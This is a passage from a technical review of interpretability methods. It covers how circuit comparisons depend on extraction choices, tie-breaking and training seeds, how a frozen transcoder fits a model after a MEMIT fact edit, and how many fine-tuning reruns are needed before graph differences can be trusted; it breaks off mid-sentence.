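The extraction method can also affect the result when no transcoder is involved. Researchers train weight-sparse models with most weights fixed at zero, in the hope that the models' own neurons will form simple circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) found circuits about 16 times smaller in these models than in ordinary, dense models that predicted text about equally well. A LessWrong post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced this, but on one of its three tasks only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. The post also found that replacing removed components with zero usually gave much smaller circuits for the same loss, so circuit size depends partly on how the rest of the model is removed.

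In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) tested such choices on proof tasks with known rules. They trained 8-layer transformers with about 416 million parameters to write the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Four tasks need one rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, and five combine rules, as in "(p and q) or r". They trained three seeds at each of five sparsity levels, from dense to 90% zero weights, and then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

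From these models they extracted three kinds of circuit:

- a core circuit, a compact set of neurons and attention outputs that preserves the correct prediction when everything else is removed
- an extended graph, which also includes the components that read, route and write information
- a pruned graph, the smallest circuit tested that stays within a chosen limit on the loss

Sheng and Fu first compared the dense model with the one in which 75% of the weights were zero. They grouped the connections by layer and type, then used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between the two models' ten strongest groups. By this measure, the models' circuits had little in common. On proofs that both models solved, the overlap was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random choice of groups weighted by their scores. On near misses, it was 0.142, compared with 0.137.

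The two models' ten highest-ranked attention heads overlapped mainly because of how the program broke ties. The overlap was 0.666 on solved proofs and 0.554 on near misses, but many heads had exactly the same score. The program took tied heads in numerical order, so it tended to choose the same ones in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, leaving the graphs and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to about 0.03. In July 2026, the abstract of *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* still listed the set of selected heads among the stable results, but the later version corrects this.

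Retraining with another seed also changed the circuits considerably. On solved proofs, the connection groups of two dense models that differed only in their seed had an average overlap of 0.363. The overlap between the dense model and the one with 50% zero weights was 0.326, so retraining alone could account for most of the difference between those two. A high overlap can also be uninformative. Extracting circuits twice from the same model gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but for the model with 75% zero weights, random sets of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77.

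The choice of circuit mattered most when Sheng and Fu compared sizes. They started reinforcement learning from models trained on single-rule proofs, on combined proofs, or on a curriculum that moved from one to the other. They then ranked the three conditions by the share of available components in the circuit:

| Circuit | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core circuit | single-rule | combined | curriculum |
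| Pruned graph, loss limit 0.04 | curriculum | single-rule | combined |
| Pruned graph, loss limit 0.08 to 0.20 | single-rule | curriculum | combined |

Curriculum training gives the smallest circuits if only the core circuit is reported, but the largest if the pruned graph is reported with a strict loss limit. The strictest limit is the least reliable, because only 30% of the searches found a circuit that met it. For the rest, the program used the candidate with the lowest loss. Across all conditions, relaxing the limit from 0.04 to 0.20 reduced the average share of components from 36% to 24%.

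The ranking was more stable within each kind of circuit. It stayed the same when Sheng and Fu repeated the core extraction, and when they represented the query and key sides of attention as separate nodes instead of one. They recommend that researchers state which circuit they report, the pruning threshold, the tie-breaking rule, the random baseline and the level at which they compare circuits.

Sheng and Fu also tested one graph statistic, the bridge fraction, by intervention. It is the share of a combined task's core circuit that lies outside the circuits for its separate rules. The bridge fraction was 0.343 and 0.161 for curriculum training on two sets of proofs and at most 0.054 in the other conditions. Curriculum training also produced the largest accuracy gains on combined proofs, at 24.6 and 31.3 percentage points, although the larger gain occurred with the smaller bridge fraction.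 In a model in which 75% of the weights were zero, removing all the bridge components lowered accuracy on the combined tasks from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, while accuracy on the matching single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or more. When they removed smaller sets of bridge and other components, matched by layer and type, how selective the bridge components were relative to the others depended on the task.

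## One edited fact traced with an unchanged transcoder

A difference between two graphs is easier to judge when the difference between the models is already known. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) changed a single fact in a language model and traced the same prompt before and after the change, using the same transcoder. They wanted to find the features that carry a fact without labeling a whole graph. Because they knew what had changed, their experiment also shows how well a fixed transcoder works on a changed model.

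In the main example, the original Gemma-2 2B places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and the edited model places it in Rome. Both models were traced with a published cross-layer transcoder that has 426,000 features.

### How the edit works

The facts come from CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They found that MLPs in the middle layers are especially important for recalling a fact, and that they do this at the last token of the subject's name. Their editing method, ROME, therefore changes one MLP layer. Its successor MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, spreads the change over several layers. Friedman and Song used MEMIT on layers 3 to 10 of Gemma's 26 layers. It works in two steps:

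1. At the last token of the subject ("Tower"), find a vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when added to the residual stream at the last of the edited layers.
2. Going up from the first edited layer, change the second matrix of each MLP so that each layer adds roughly an equal part of this vector.

For a single fact, the change to one layer's matrix is

Δ = *r* *k*ᵀ (*C* + *k* *k*ᵀ)⁻¹.

Here *k* contains the MLP's neuron activations at "Tower", *r* is the vector the layer should add, and *C* summarises the neuron activations on ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs existing knowledge as little as possible. On any other input, with neuron activations *k*′, the layer's output changes by

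Δ*k*′ = *r* × *s*, where *s* = *k*ᵀ (*C* + *k* *k*ᵀ)⁻¹ *k*′.

The edited layer always adds the same vector, scaled by the single number *s*. For an input that has little in common with "Eiffel Tower", *s* is close to zero. But the model's computation at "Tower" doesn't depend on the words that follow, so the layer adds nearly the same multiple of that vector whether the rest of the prompt is about the tower's city or its height.

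### Four combinations of model and transcoder

Friedman and Song also trained the transcoder further to adapt it to the edited model. With two models and two transcoders, they could trace each prompt in four ways and compare pairs that differ only in the model or only in the transcoder.

| What stays the same | What changes | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcoder | Original model → edited model | The edit, including any loss of fit it causes |
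| Edited model | Original transcoder → adapted transcoder | The effect of adapting the transcoder |
| Original model | Original transcoder → adapted transcoder | What adaptation does without any edit |

The last comparison is a control. If the adapted transcoder also gives a different graph for the original model, the extra training has changed the dictionary. A fourth comparison, between the two models using the adapted transcoder, would show whether the apparent effect of the edit depends on the transcoder.

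### The frozen transcoder fits worse where the model changed

In 20 trials, each with one edited fact, the replacement score on the edited prompts fell by a median of about 0.3 and the completeness score by about 0.06. The scores also fell on paraphrases of the same fact, but neither changed much on prompts about other subjects.

On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the edited model's replacement score was 0.49, so about half of the influence on "Rome" started at error nodes. The completeness score, which is more lenient, fell less.

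Friedman and Song suggest that the error nodes account for what the transcoder can no longer model, but they call this an inference from two summary scores. The definitions give another reason to expect this. At "Tower", the MLP in layer 3 receives the same input in both models, because the edit hasn't changed anything before it. The transcoder uses only this input, so its features and reconstruction are also the same. But the edited MLP's output includes the vector added at layer 3, so that entire vector goes into the error node.

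From layer 4 onwards, the residual stream already contains part of the new vector, and features can activate on it. But the transcoder hasn't learned what the changed weights in layers 4 to 10 do.

The lower score is thus partly due to the unchanged transcoder. A transcoder trained on the edited model, with enough text about the Eiffel Tower, might represent the new fact with a single clear feature, so the score alone doesn't show that the edited model recalls the tower's location in a more obscure way. A high error share, which He and colleagues read as a sign of fragile reasoning, can therefore come from a change in the weights alone.

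The damage grows when MEMIT edits more facts at once. The replacement score on edited prompts fell from 0.47 with one edited fact to 0.36 with ten, then stayed near 0.35 up to 1,000 facts. Completeness fell only from 0.85 to 0.82, so a researcher who checked only completeness would probably miss most of the damage.

### Why adapting the transcoder did not help

The adapted transcoder hardly improved either score. This was a weak test, because training stopped as soon as the transcoder worked as well on the edited model as the original transcoder had on the original model. Friedman and Song measured this on general Wikipedia text, where one edited fact makes almost no difference. All 20 runs stopped at the first check, after 100 training steps and about 181,000 tokens.

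In the control on the original model, the two transcoders gave nearly the same activations, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98, which confirms that the brief training had changed little. The result shows that brief training on general text doesn't repair a local loss of fit, and that a good average fit on such text can hide one. Because the training changed so little, the result leaves open whether a transcoder can learn an edited fact.

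With many edits, the opposite problem appeared. The training ran much longer, in some cases to its limit of 30 million tokens, and changed the transcoder's behaviour on the original model too. At 50 edits, the similarity in the control fell to about 0.2 and later recovered to only about 0.75. Differences between the two transcoders' graphs of the edited model could then come from this drift as well as from a better fit to the edits. Friedman and Song therefore kept the original transcoder for their main results, which also let them use the published example texts for its features. Those texts might no longer describe the features of an adapted transcoder.

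### Nearly every node counts as new

Because the dictionary and the prompt stay the same, each node can be matched to the same feature at the same token in the other model. Friedman and Song say a node appeared if it is active only in the edited model, and disappeared if it is active only in the original. Over 500 edits, 94.4% of the nodes in the edited model's graph had appeared, and 27.2% of those in the original graph had disappeared.

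The shared nodes make up 5.6% of the edited graph and 72.8% of the original one, so the edited graph has about 13 times as many nodes (72.8 / 5.6). This ratio is rough because the percentages summarise many edits. The increase probably occurs because the added vector creates internal states unlike those in the transcoder's training data, which makes many features cross their thresholds. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome shouldn't require so many new concepts. In the experiment with more edits per model, the number of active features per token rose by a further factor of about 6.7 between one edit and 1,000.

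A raw list of new nodes is therefore almost useless for finding what changed. Nodes that had become more active were slightly less common among the most influential nodes than in the graph as a whole.

### A floor from unrelated prompts

To shorten the list, Friedman and Song measured how much activations change where the edit should have no effect. Each CounterFact record comes with neighbourhood prompts, which ask about other subjects that share the original answer. For the Eiffel Tower, these could be about other landmarks in Paris. The floor is calculated separately for each edit:

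1. Trace the neighbourhood prompts in both models with the original transcoder.
2. Record the absolute change in every node's activation.
3. Take the 99th percentile of these changes as the floor.
4. On the edited prompt, keep only the nodes whose activation changed by more than the floor.

Suppose, for example, that 99% of the nodes on the neighbourhood prompts change by less than 2. A feature that goes from 0 to 1.5 on the Eiffel Tower prompt would then be dropped, and one that goes from 0 to 6 would be kept.

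With the floor, the share that counts as changed falls to 14.0% of the edited graph and 3.2% of the original. The changed nodes that remain in the edited graph are also more relevant, since they are two to three times as common among its most influential nodes as in the whole graph.

By construction, about 1% of the nodes on the neighbourhood prompts also exceed the floor. In a graph with 10,000 nodes, around 100 could pass without any relevant change. This is a small part of the 14.0% but matters more for the 3.2%. The same floor applies to all features, so it favours those that normally have large activations. Friedman and Song haven't systematically tuned the percentile.

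A more basic limitation is that the neighbourhood prompts never mention the Eiffel Tower, so the edit is almost inactive on them and the transcoder still fits well. Because the floor is calculated from these prompts, it can't remove features that change because the transcoder fits badly at "Tower".

Side effects that appear only when the prompt mentions the subject also pass the floor, and they can be large. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) describes a GPT-2 model edited with ROME to place the Louvre in Rome. After a mention of the Louvre, the model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

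They tested this systematically by putting the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt and counting how often the model still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the edited-in one. In GPT-J (6 billion parameters) edited with MEMIT, adding the statement lowered this share from 0.82 to 0.40. In the unedited model it lowered the share from 0.83 to 0.63, because the statement itself suggests the wrong answer. The edit therefore accounts for about half of the drop in the edited model. Without the added statement, the edit would have looked almost harmless, since the edited and unedited models scored 0.82 and 0.83.

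A stricter floor could use prompts that mention the subject but ask about something other than its city, such as the Eiffel Tower's height. This floor would include the edit's general effects at "Tower", so the nodes above it would be more specific to the city. Neither floor would measure how much the graph varies with the transcoder's seed, which requires training transcoders with different seeds.

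### Testing the selected features

Friedman and Song then tested whether the selected features affect the answer. They ranked the nodes by how much their influence on the answer ("Paris" in the original graph, "Rome" in the edited one) had changed. They then changed the top nodes on each side all at once in the original model. Activating the features that appeared should raise the new answer's logit, and suppressing those that disappeared should lower the old answer's.

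For comparison, they changed the same number of nodes chosen by other rules. The selected features had a substantially larger effect than the most active features in the graph or a random set. Ranking the whole graph by influence was a much stronger baseline. The table gives the change in the answer's logit, relative to the average logit, for the top 5% of nodes across 24 edits.

| Test | Features selected by the comparison | Most influential features |
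|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer, no floor | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Raise the new answer, with floor | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Lower the old answer, no floor | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old answer, with floor | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Comparing the two models helps find features that produce the new answer. For the old answer, the comparison adds almost nothing without the floor and does worse with it. This makes sense because the original graph already shows which features promote "Paris". Friedman and Song also report that their selected sets overlap heavily with the most influential nodes.

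The advantage for the new answer is fairly consistent but rests on few cases. In the 12 edits that Friedman and Song compared individually without the floor, their selection did better in 9 to 11, depending on how many nodes they changed. If each comparison were a coin toss, 9 or more wins would occur about 7% of the time, and 11 or more about 0.3%. The effect sizes are also optimistic, because Friedman and Song tried several strengths and ranges of layers for every set and used the best result.

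When they changed single features in eight edits, the influence ranking usually did better than their selection. The exception was raising the new answer with the floor applied, where their selection did better once they included at least the top 5%.

They also tried five other ways of ranking the changed nodes. Four worked about as well as the original ranking, mainly because all of them multiply by the relative change in activation, which is at its maximum for nearly every selected node. The fifth used only changes in how a node's outgoing edges were distributed. It did no better than random choice, so in this experiment changes in edges were a poor guide to which features mattered for the edit.

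All these interventions were made in the original model, so they show that the features that appeared can push that model towards "Rome", but not whether the edited model relies on them to give that answer. Half of the influence on "Rome" starts at error nodes, so much of the real path could bypass these features or begin before them.

### Features for Rome and features for the edit

The selected features for the Eiffel Tower mostly make sense. The highest-ranked disappeared feature is active on text such as "Grand Palais at Paris", and another is active on "Louvre Museum in Paris". The appeared features include ones for Roman antiquity, for Romulus and Remus, and for rival popes in Rome and Avignon, so the method finds features for related knowledge as well as for the name of the city. Some selected features are less specific. The example texts for some of the top 15 disappeared features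 are about Philadelphia and Jerusalem.

The positions of these nodes are also consistent with the edit. Most disappeared nodes are in layers 15 to 25 at the end of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer. Many appeared nodes are in layers 7 to 10 at "Tower", where MEMIT makes its changes, and others are in late layers at the end of the prompt. Two other edits produced the same pattern. In one, which changed the Taj Mahal's religion from Islam to Christianity, a feature promoting "Protestant" and "churches" replaced one promoting "Shah" and "Allah".

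Some features recurred across unrelated edits. Friedman and Song counted how many of 25 edits had each feature among the top 15 on either side. The "Grand Palais" feature appeared in four, all about French facts, as expected of a feature for French knowledge. But a feature in layer 7 appeared in 12 edits and one in layer 5 appeared in five, and their example texts had no recognisable theme. Both were active at the subject inside the edited layers, so they probably respond to MEMIT's intervention rather than to any particular fact. A third feature without a clear theme, in layer 25, appeared in 11 edits.

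The layer 7 feature ranks second among the appeared features for the Eiffel Tower. An analyst who studied only this edit could easily have mistaken it for part of the model's knowledge about Rome. Counting how many edits a feature appears in takes little work and can catch such cases, but filtering by that count could also remove a feature that many facts really share.

Research on other models supports the idea that unrelated edits have something in common. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask to undo many edits by setting a fixed selection of the edited weights to zero. For MEMIT, the mask removed 4.5% to 8.8% of the weights in one edited layer. On facts it had not been trained on, the models then preferred the original answer in 70% to 78% of cases, compared with at most about 7% before masking. One mask could not have done this if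 every edit depended on different weights. Applying a mask during ROME editing also cut the success rate of the edits from 98% to 38%. Edits also leave specific traces. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports a method that recovers the new answer from the edited weights alone with more than 88% accuracy.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress the old fact without erasing it. The edited layer adds an unusually strong signal, and attention in later layers then contributes much more to the new answer. Their study covered GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, so Gemma may not behave the same way. If it does, an attribution graph may miss an important part of the edit, because it freezes attention patterns and so can't show why a head attends more to the subject.

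### What an edit can teach about fine-tuning

Before applying a comparison method to a model that has changed in unknown ways, researchers can test whether it finds an edit they made themselves. The experiment by Friedman and Song also gives a reason to distrust frozen transcoders where a fine-tuned model differs most from its base model. Good scores on general text wouldn't remove this doubt, because scores on unrelated prompts stayed good in this experiment too.

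The size of the problem may be quite different after ordinary fine-tuning. MEMIT calculates one vector for one subject and inserts it into a few MLP layers. Fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the model, including the attention layers, and often adjusts abilities the model already has. The transcoder's errors on a fine-tuned model might be smaller than its errors on an edited fact, but spread across all prompts.

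The same new fact can behave differently depending on the editing method. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also inserted facts by fine-tuning a single layer with a limit on how far each weight could move. When they put the new statement in front of the neighbourhood prompts, the share with the right preference fell from 0.79 to 0.54. This drop is close to the unedited model's and much smaller than the drop after MEMIT.

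The floor may not carry over either, because it assumes that unrelated prompts are unaffected. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, including 20 trained on invented documents containing false facts. It compares their activations with those of the original models on the first five tokens of random web texts. The average difference often revealed the subject of the training, even though the texts were unrelated to it. Adding that difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking made it write about cakes in response to an unrelated request.

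For such a model, a floor measured on unrelated prompts would include part of the real effect of fine-tuning. Features that changed across all prompts could fall below that floor, so the comparison would miss the broadest changes. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, so findings from narrow fine-tuning may not apply to the broad training that turns a base model into an assistant.

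## Fine-tuning repeated with different seeds

Two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their seed produce different weights. When a researcher compares a base model with one fine-tuned version, part of the difference is therefore specific to that run. Measuring this part requires repeating the fine-tuning with different seeds, because a noise floor estimated from unrelated prompts uses only one fine-tuned model.

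Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, did this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. They used three kinds of training:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. The 900 examples were about function calling, in which the model answers a request by writing a command for another program.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to prefer one answer over another. They made 398 pairs of answers from the same material.
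- GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model's own correct answers.

The SFT and DPO runs used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The matrices amounted to 0.37% of the model's parameters. The seed set the matrices' starting values and, for SFT, the order of the data.

### Graphs of features that are active together

The graphs of Chen and colleagues are much simpler than attribution graphs. The nodes are features from two sparse autoencoders, which read the residual stream at layers 14 and 22. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, of which 50 are active per token. An edge connects feature i at layer 14 to feature j at layer 22, and its weight is

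*w*(i→j) = the average of *a*(i) × *a*(j) over 500 passages from the Pile,

where *a* is a feature's activation at the last token of a passage. For each passage, only the 2,000 largest products count. The graph keeps the 10,000 edges with the largest weights.

An edge therefore means that two features tend to be strong on the same text, rather than being a calculated effect of one on the other. The graph has no input tokens, error nodes or logits, and it summarises 500 prompts instead of explaining one. But Chen and colleagues apply the same autoencoders, trained on the base model, to every version, so dictionary seeds can't add to the differences. Friedman and Song did much the same with their transcoder. Chen and colleagues' way of calibrating a comparison would also work for attribution graphs, although the differences could be much larger or smaller.

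### The difference between two runs of one recipe

If fine-tuning changes 12 nodes in a graph, that means little when a second run of the same recipe gives a graph that differs from the first by 10 nodes. For example, every graph, including the base model's, might contain or lack 5 nodes by accident because they are close to a cutoff. Any two graphs would then differ by 10 nodes for this reason alone, so the recipe would account for only 2 of the 12.

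Listing the changes shared by both runs wouldn't isolate those 2 nodes, because there would be 7 such changes, and 5 of them would only undo what was in the base graph by chance.

Chen and colleagues measured the difference between two graphs as 1 minus the Jaccard index of their edges, so 0 means identical graphs. They counted a fine-tuned model as outside the range of its reruns if it differed from the base model by more than any two runs of the recipe differed from each other.

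| Training | Difference between two runs | Difference from the base model | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

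(The first row includes an earlier SFT run as well as the four that set the range.)

SFT clearly passes this test. On average, SFT replaces about 306 of the base graph's 10,000 edges, while two SFT graphs differ from each other in about 181. By the same reasoning as in the invented example, the recipe accounts for roughly 125 replaced edges, or just over 1% of the graph. Attributing all 306 to the recipe would overstate its effect more than twofold.

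The DPO results are at the edge of the range and don't become clearer with more training. The GRPO results are inside the range, but in the one GRPO run that Chen and colleagues tested for accuracy, the share of correct answers on 100 held-out function-calling problems rose from 53% to about 89%. The model had learned something that the graph comparison didn't detect. The GRPO runs also differed in length, and one used a different reward, which probably widened their range and made a real effect easier to miss.

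### What four seeds can establish

Chen and colleagues prove a limit on what such a test can show. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the graph no more than a rerun does, so that the base model behaves like one more run. With four runs there are then five interchangeable graphs. At most one of the five can be the odd one out, meaning that it is further from each of the other four than any of those are from one another. The chance that this is the base graph is therefore at most 1 in 5. For *k* runs, the limit is

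p ≤ 1 / (*k* + 1).

A larger effect doesn't lower this limit. The original SFT model was 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average difference between runs, which would normally suggest a very small probability. But that standard deviation comes from six distances among only four runs, and the distances aren't independent because each run appears in three of them. Chen and colleagues therefore use the 17.8 only to describe the size of the effect.

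Reaching the usual 5% significance level takes at least 19 runs, and every run's difference from the base model must fall outside the range of differences between runs. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs, and all 20 fell outside the range of their 190 pairwise differences, which gives a limit of 1 in 21, or 4.8%. Four runs of SFT without LoRA also fell outside their own range, differing from the base model by 0.31–0.32 and from one another by 0.10–0.13.

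Even these limits depend on treating the base model as one more run, although every run starts from it. Comparing two recipes avoids this assumption. After 29 steps, all four SFT graphs were further from the base graph than any of the four DPO graphs. Only two of the 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four separate the groups completely, one in each direction, so if the recipes made no difference, complete separation would happen at most 2.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues did this calculation after seeing the results. The recipes also used different data, and the learning rate for SFT was ten times as high, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

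Four runs are enough to estimate how much a recipe's results vary between seeds and to recognise an effect far larger than that variation. They can't establish a small effect, and a result within the range of variation can't rule one out, because all the runs might share a change smaller than the differences between them.

### Why more prompts don't replace more runs

The 500 passages behind each graph all go through the same weights, so they count as only one repetition of the fine-tuning experiment. Using more passages would describe that fine-tuned model more precisely, but if the run happened to produce an unusual feature, every passage could show it.

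*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found the same problem with ordinary test scores. It repeated a fine-tuning recipe with different seeds while keeping the training data, the benchmark and the number of steps fixed. The variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that training contributes 2 to the variance of a score and the choice of questions contributes 1. Using ten times as many questions would lower the total from 3 to 2.1, while averaging four runs on the original questions would lower it to 1.5.

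To compare attribution graphs, a researcher would first have to combine the results from all prompts into one result per run, such as the number of features that changed. The sample size is then the number of runs. This standard is hard to meet because model developers often release only one version. Chen and colleagues also compared the published stages of Tulu 3, a fine-tuned series based on Llama-3.1-8B. To estimate the variation between runs, they had only one pair of models, which also differed in training method. Even two runs of the same recipe could give a limit of 1 in 3 at best, so they treat this comparison only as a check on consistency.

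### Tests registered in advance

Before training the DPO models, Chen and colleagues recorded a rule that they would claim an effect only if all four runs fell outside the range. At 12 steps, only three did, so by that rule DPO could not be distinguished from its reruns. They also preregistered the Llama-3.1-8B experiment, in which SFT passed.

In their first analysis of DPO, 0 of 4 runs fell outside the range after 12 steps, 2 after 29 and 4 after 60, and they interpreted this as an effect that depended on the amount of training. They then discovered that they had built the base graph on one type of graphics processor and most of the other graphs on different types. With the same model, data and software, rebuilding the base graph on a newer processor changed it by 0.037, about as much as a new SFT seed does. When they built every graph in the comparison on one type, the counts became 3,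 1 and 3, and they withdrew their interpretation.

Different rounding may reorder the edges close to the 10,000-edge cutoff. Very similar differences appear between processors, between reruns, and between the base model and its DPO or GRPO versions. Much of the 0.03–0.04 difference common to these comparisons may therefore come from edges that any small disturbance would reorder. Attribution graphs also have cutoffs, so researchers comparing two models should build both sets of graphs on the same hardware.

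The choice of prompts also mattered. When Chen and colleagues used function-calling prompts, the SFT graph differed from the base graph by 0.288, several times the difference on general text. But the GRPO runs, which served as the reference here, differed from one another by 0.181 to 0.333, so this larger difference was weaker evidence of an effect than the smaller one. Researchers who trace only prompts from the fine-tuning task, a natural choice, could find large differences that don't exceed the variation between runs.

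### A reproducible difference without a known mechanism

SFT's effect on the graph was partly concentrated on one feature. Chen and colleagues found 138 edges that the base model and all the GRPO runs kept but the original SFT model dropped. Of these, 86 led to a layer-22 feature for numbers, spaces and markup, which is active on 62% of tokens. The lost edges suggested that SFT had weakened the influence of general text features on that feature.

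Removing the source features' contributions at layer 14 made the layer-22 feature 4.9% stronger in the base model and 5.7% stronger in the SFT model. The source features were therefore suppressing it, even though the edges had positive weights, and the suppression was no weaker after SFT. Fine-tuning had changed how often or how strongly the features were active together without weakening their causal connection.

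A larger registered test used 4,816 new prompts. Chen and colleagues selected the layer-14 features that belonged only to edges found in one of the two graphs. They replaced these features' activations with values from another prompt and measured the change in the model's output. In the SFT model, replacing the SFT-specific features changed the output, on average, 12 times as much as replacing random features that were active about equally often. The ratio of the medians was 3.5, so some prompts with very large effects raised the average.

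If SFT had given these features a new role, their effect relative to the base-specific features should have been larger in the SFT model than in the base model. It was slightly smaller in graphs of 10,000 and 5,000 edges. In graphs of 2,000 edges, the base-specific features had less effect than random ones, so Chen and colleagues could not interpret the comparison. Their registered verdict was "mixed", and they claim only that the graph changed, not that the mechanism did.

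Detecting SFT did not depend on what the features meant. When Chen and colleagues replaced the autoencoders with one set of random directions, SFT was about as easy to distinguish from the GRPO runs as before. A reproducible difference between two graphs is therefore not evidence that the labels on the graphs' nodes are right.

### Arithmetic circuits before and after fine-tuning

An earlier study by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, reports results without repeated training. They chose tasks that a model does badly at first, since earlier work had mostly examined tasks that models could already do. They mainly used Pythia-1.4B and five kinds of problem: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. On sums with numbers up to 300, fine-tuning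 with LoRA raised accuracy from 18.3% to as much as 80.5%.

They used 80% of each dataset for fine-tuning and the rest to find circuits with EAP-IG, the method that Li and Subramani also used. They extracted a circuit before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints during it, each time keeping 5% of the model's edges. Their faithfulness score compares the performance of the circuit, F(C), with that of the whole model, F(M):

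faithfulness = 1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / F(M).

The faithfulness score was above 80% on most tasks, before and after fine-tuning. The lowest score in the main comparison was 77.5%, for addition and subtraction before fine-tuning. A circuit can be faithful to a model that gets most answers wrong, because the score measures only whether the circuit behaves like the model.

They also introduced a robustness score. To compute it, they altered between 10% and 90% of the problems, for example by changing 7 + 12 to 7 + 15, extracted the circuit again and calculated the Jaccard index between the old and new edges. Circuits from the original and fine-tuned models were more robust than those from a model with random weights. The score measures how similar a circuit remains when the data changes but the weights don't, so it doesn't test whether a second fine-tuning run would produce the same circuit.

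To measure change during training, they counted the nodes or edges that entered or left the circuit between successive checkpoints and divided the average count by the number in the first circuit. This rate was two to three times as high for edges as for nodes, and it was highest in OPT-6.7B, the largest of the three models they compared. They concluded that fine-tuning creates new circuits mainly by rearranging connections.

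Edges changed more than nodes partly because a node stays in the circuit as long as it keeps one edge. In a hypothetical circuit with 20 nodes and 100 edges, 30 edges could change without any node leaving. The changes became smaller towards the end of training, which Wang and colleagues describe as convergence, but different runs can still converge on different circuits.

Wang and colleagues averaged accuracy over five seeds when they compared fine-tuning methods, but they report no circuits from repeated runs, so their results don't show how many of the changed edges would change again with a different seed. They do provide some indirect evidence that the changes are informative. When they gave more trainable parameters to the five layers with the most edge changes, accuracy on sums up to 300 was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% for five random layers. This supports the choice of layers more than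 the importance of any single edge.

### Later checks on circuit stability

Wang and colleagues might have found a different list of changed edges if they had used other problems. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* has since proposed CEAP, a modification of EAP-IG that makes circuits depend less on the sample of prompts. A more stable extraction method would make the list less sensitive to the choice of problems, but it can't reduce the differences between fine-tuning runs.

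"Seed" can refer to the randomness in training a model or in extracting a circuit from it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits from 40 seeds overlapped by more than 95% even in the least stable cases. Those seeds affected only the random steps of the extraction, for a fixed image-recognition model, so the result doesn't measure the effect of retraining.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) compares circuits across three seeds of a method that fine-tunes a model to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections (edges). The median Jaccard index for edges ranged from 0.53 to 0.83 across four tasks. The lowest value, for completing a sentence with the right name, was still 205 times what random circuits of the same size would give.

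That comparison with random circuits shows that the runs have something in common, but it is a much easier test than a comparison with reruns. With a Jaccard index of 0.53, nearly half of the two circuits' combined edges appear in only one of them. On the same task, the larger circuit contained 93% of the smaller one's edges, so much of the difference was in how many edges each circuit included. If a base model's circuit and a fine-tuned model's circuit also had an index of 0.53, their overlap would be far above chance, but they would differ no more than the circuits from two runs of the same training.

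## Dictionaries trained to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version

When a frozen transcoder fits the fine-tuned model too poorly, a researcher has four alternatives.

| Dictionary | What stays comparable | What the researcher loses |
|---|---|---|
| One for each model, matched afterwards | Only the features that find a partner | Differences between training runs look like differences between models |
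| One, trained further on the second model | Every feature keeps its number | A feature can turn into a different one under the same number |
| One, trained on both models together | Every feature has one activation and a direction in each model | The training loss influences which features look exclusive to one model |
| One, trained only on the change | Every feature belongs to the change | The computation that the models share no longer appears as features |

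Training a separate dictionary for each model fits each one best, but most features in one dictionary may have no match in the other. Paulo and Belrose found this even for two dictionaries trained on the same model. The other three approaches avoid having to match features.

### Learning only the change in the MLPs

In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary on the change between a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. DeepSeek made the reasoning model by fine-tuning the base model on long written solutions from its larger model R1. The reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it answers.

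At each of the 28 layers, a small transcoder *T* runs alongside the base model's MLP and learns to supply what is missing:

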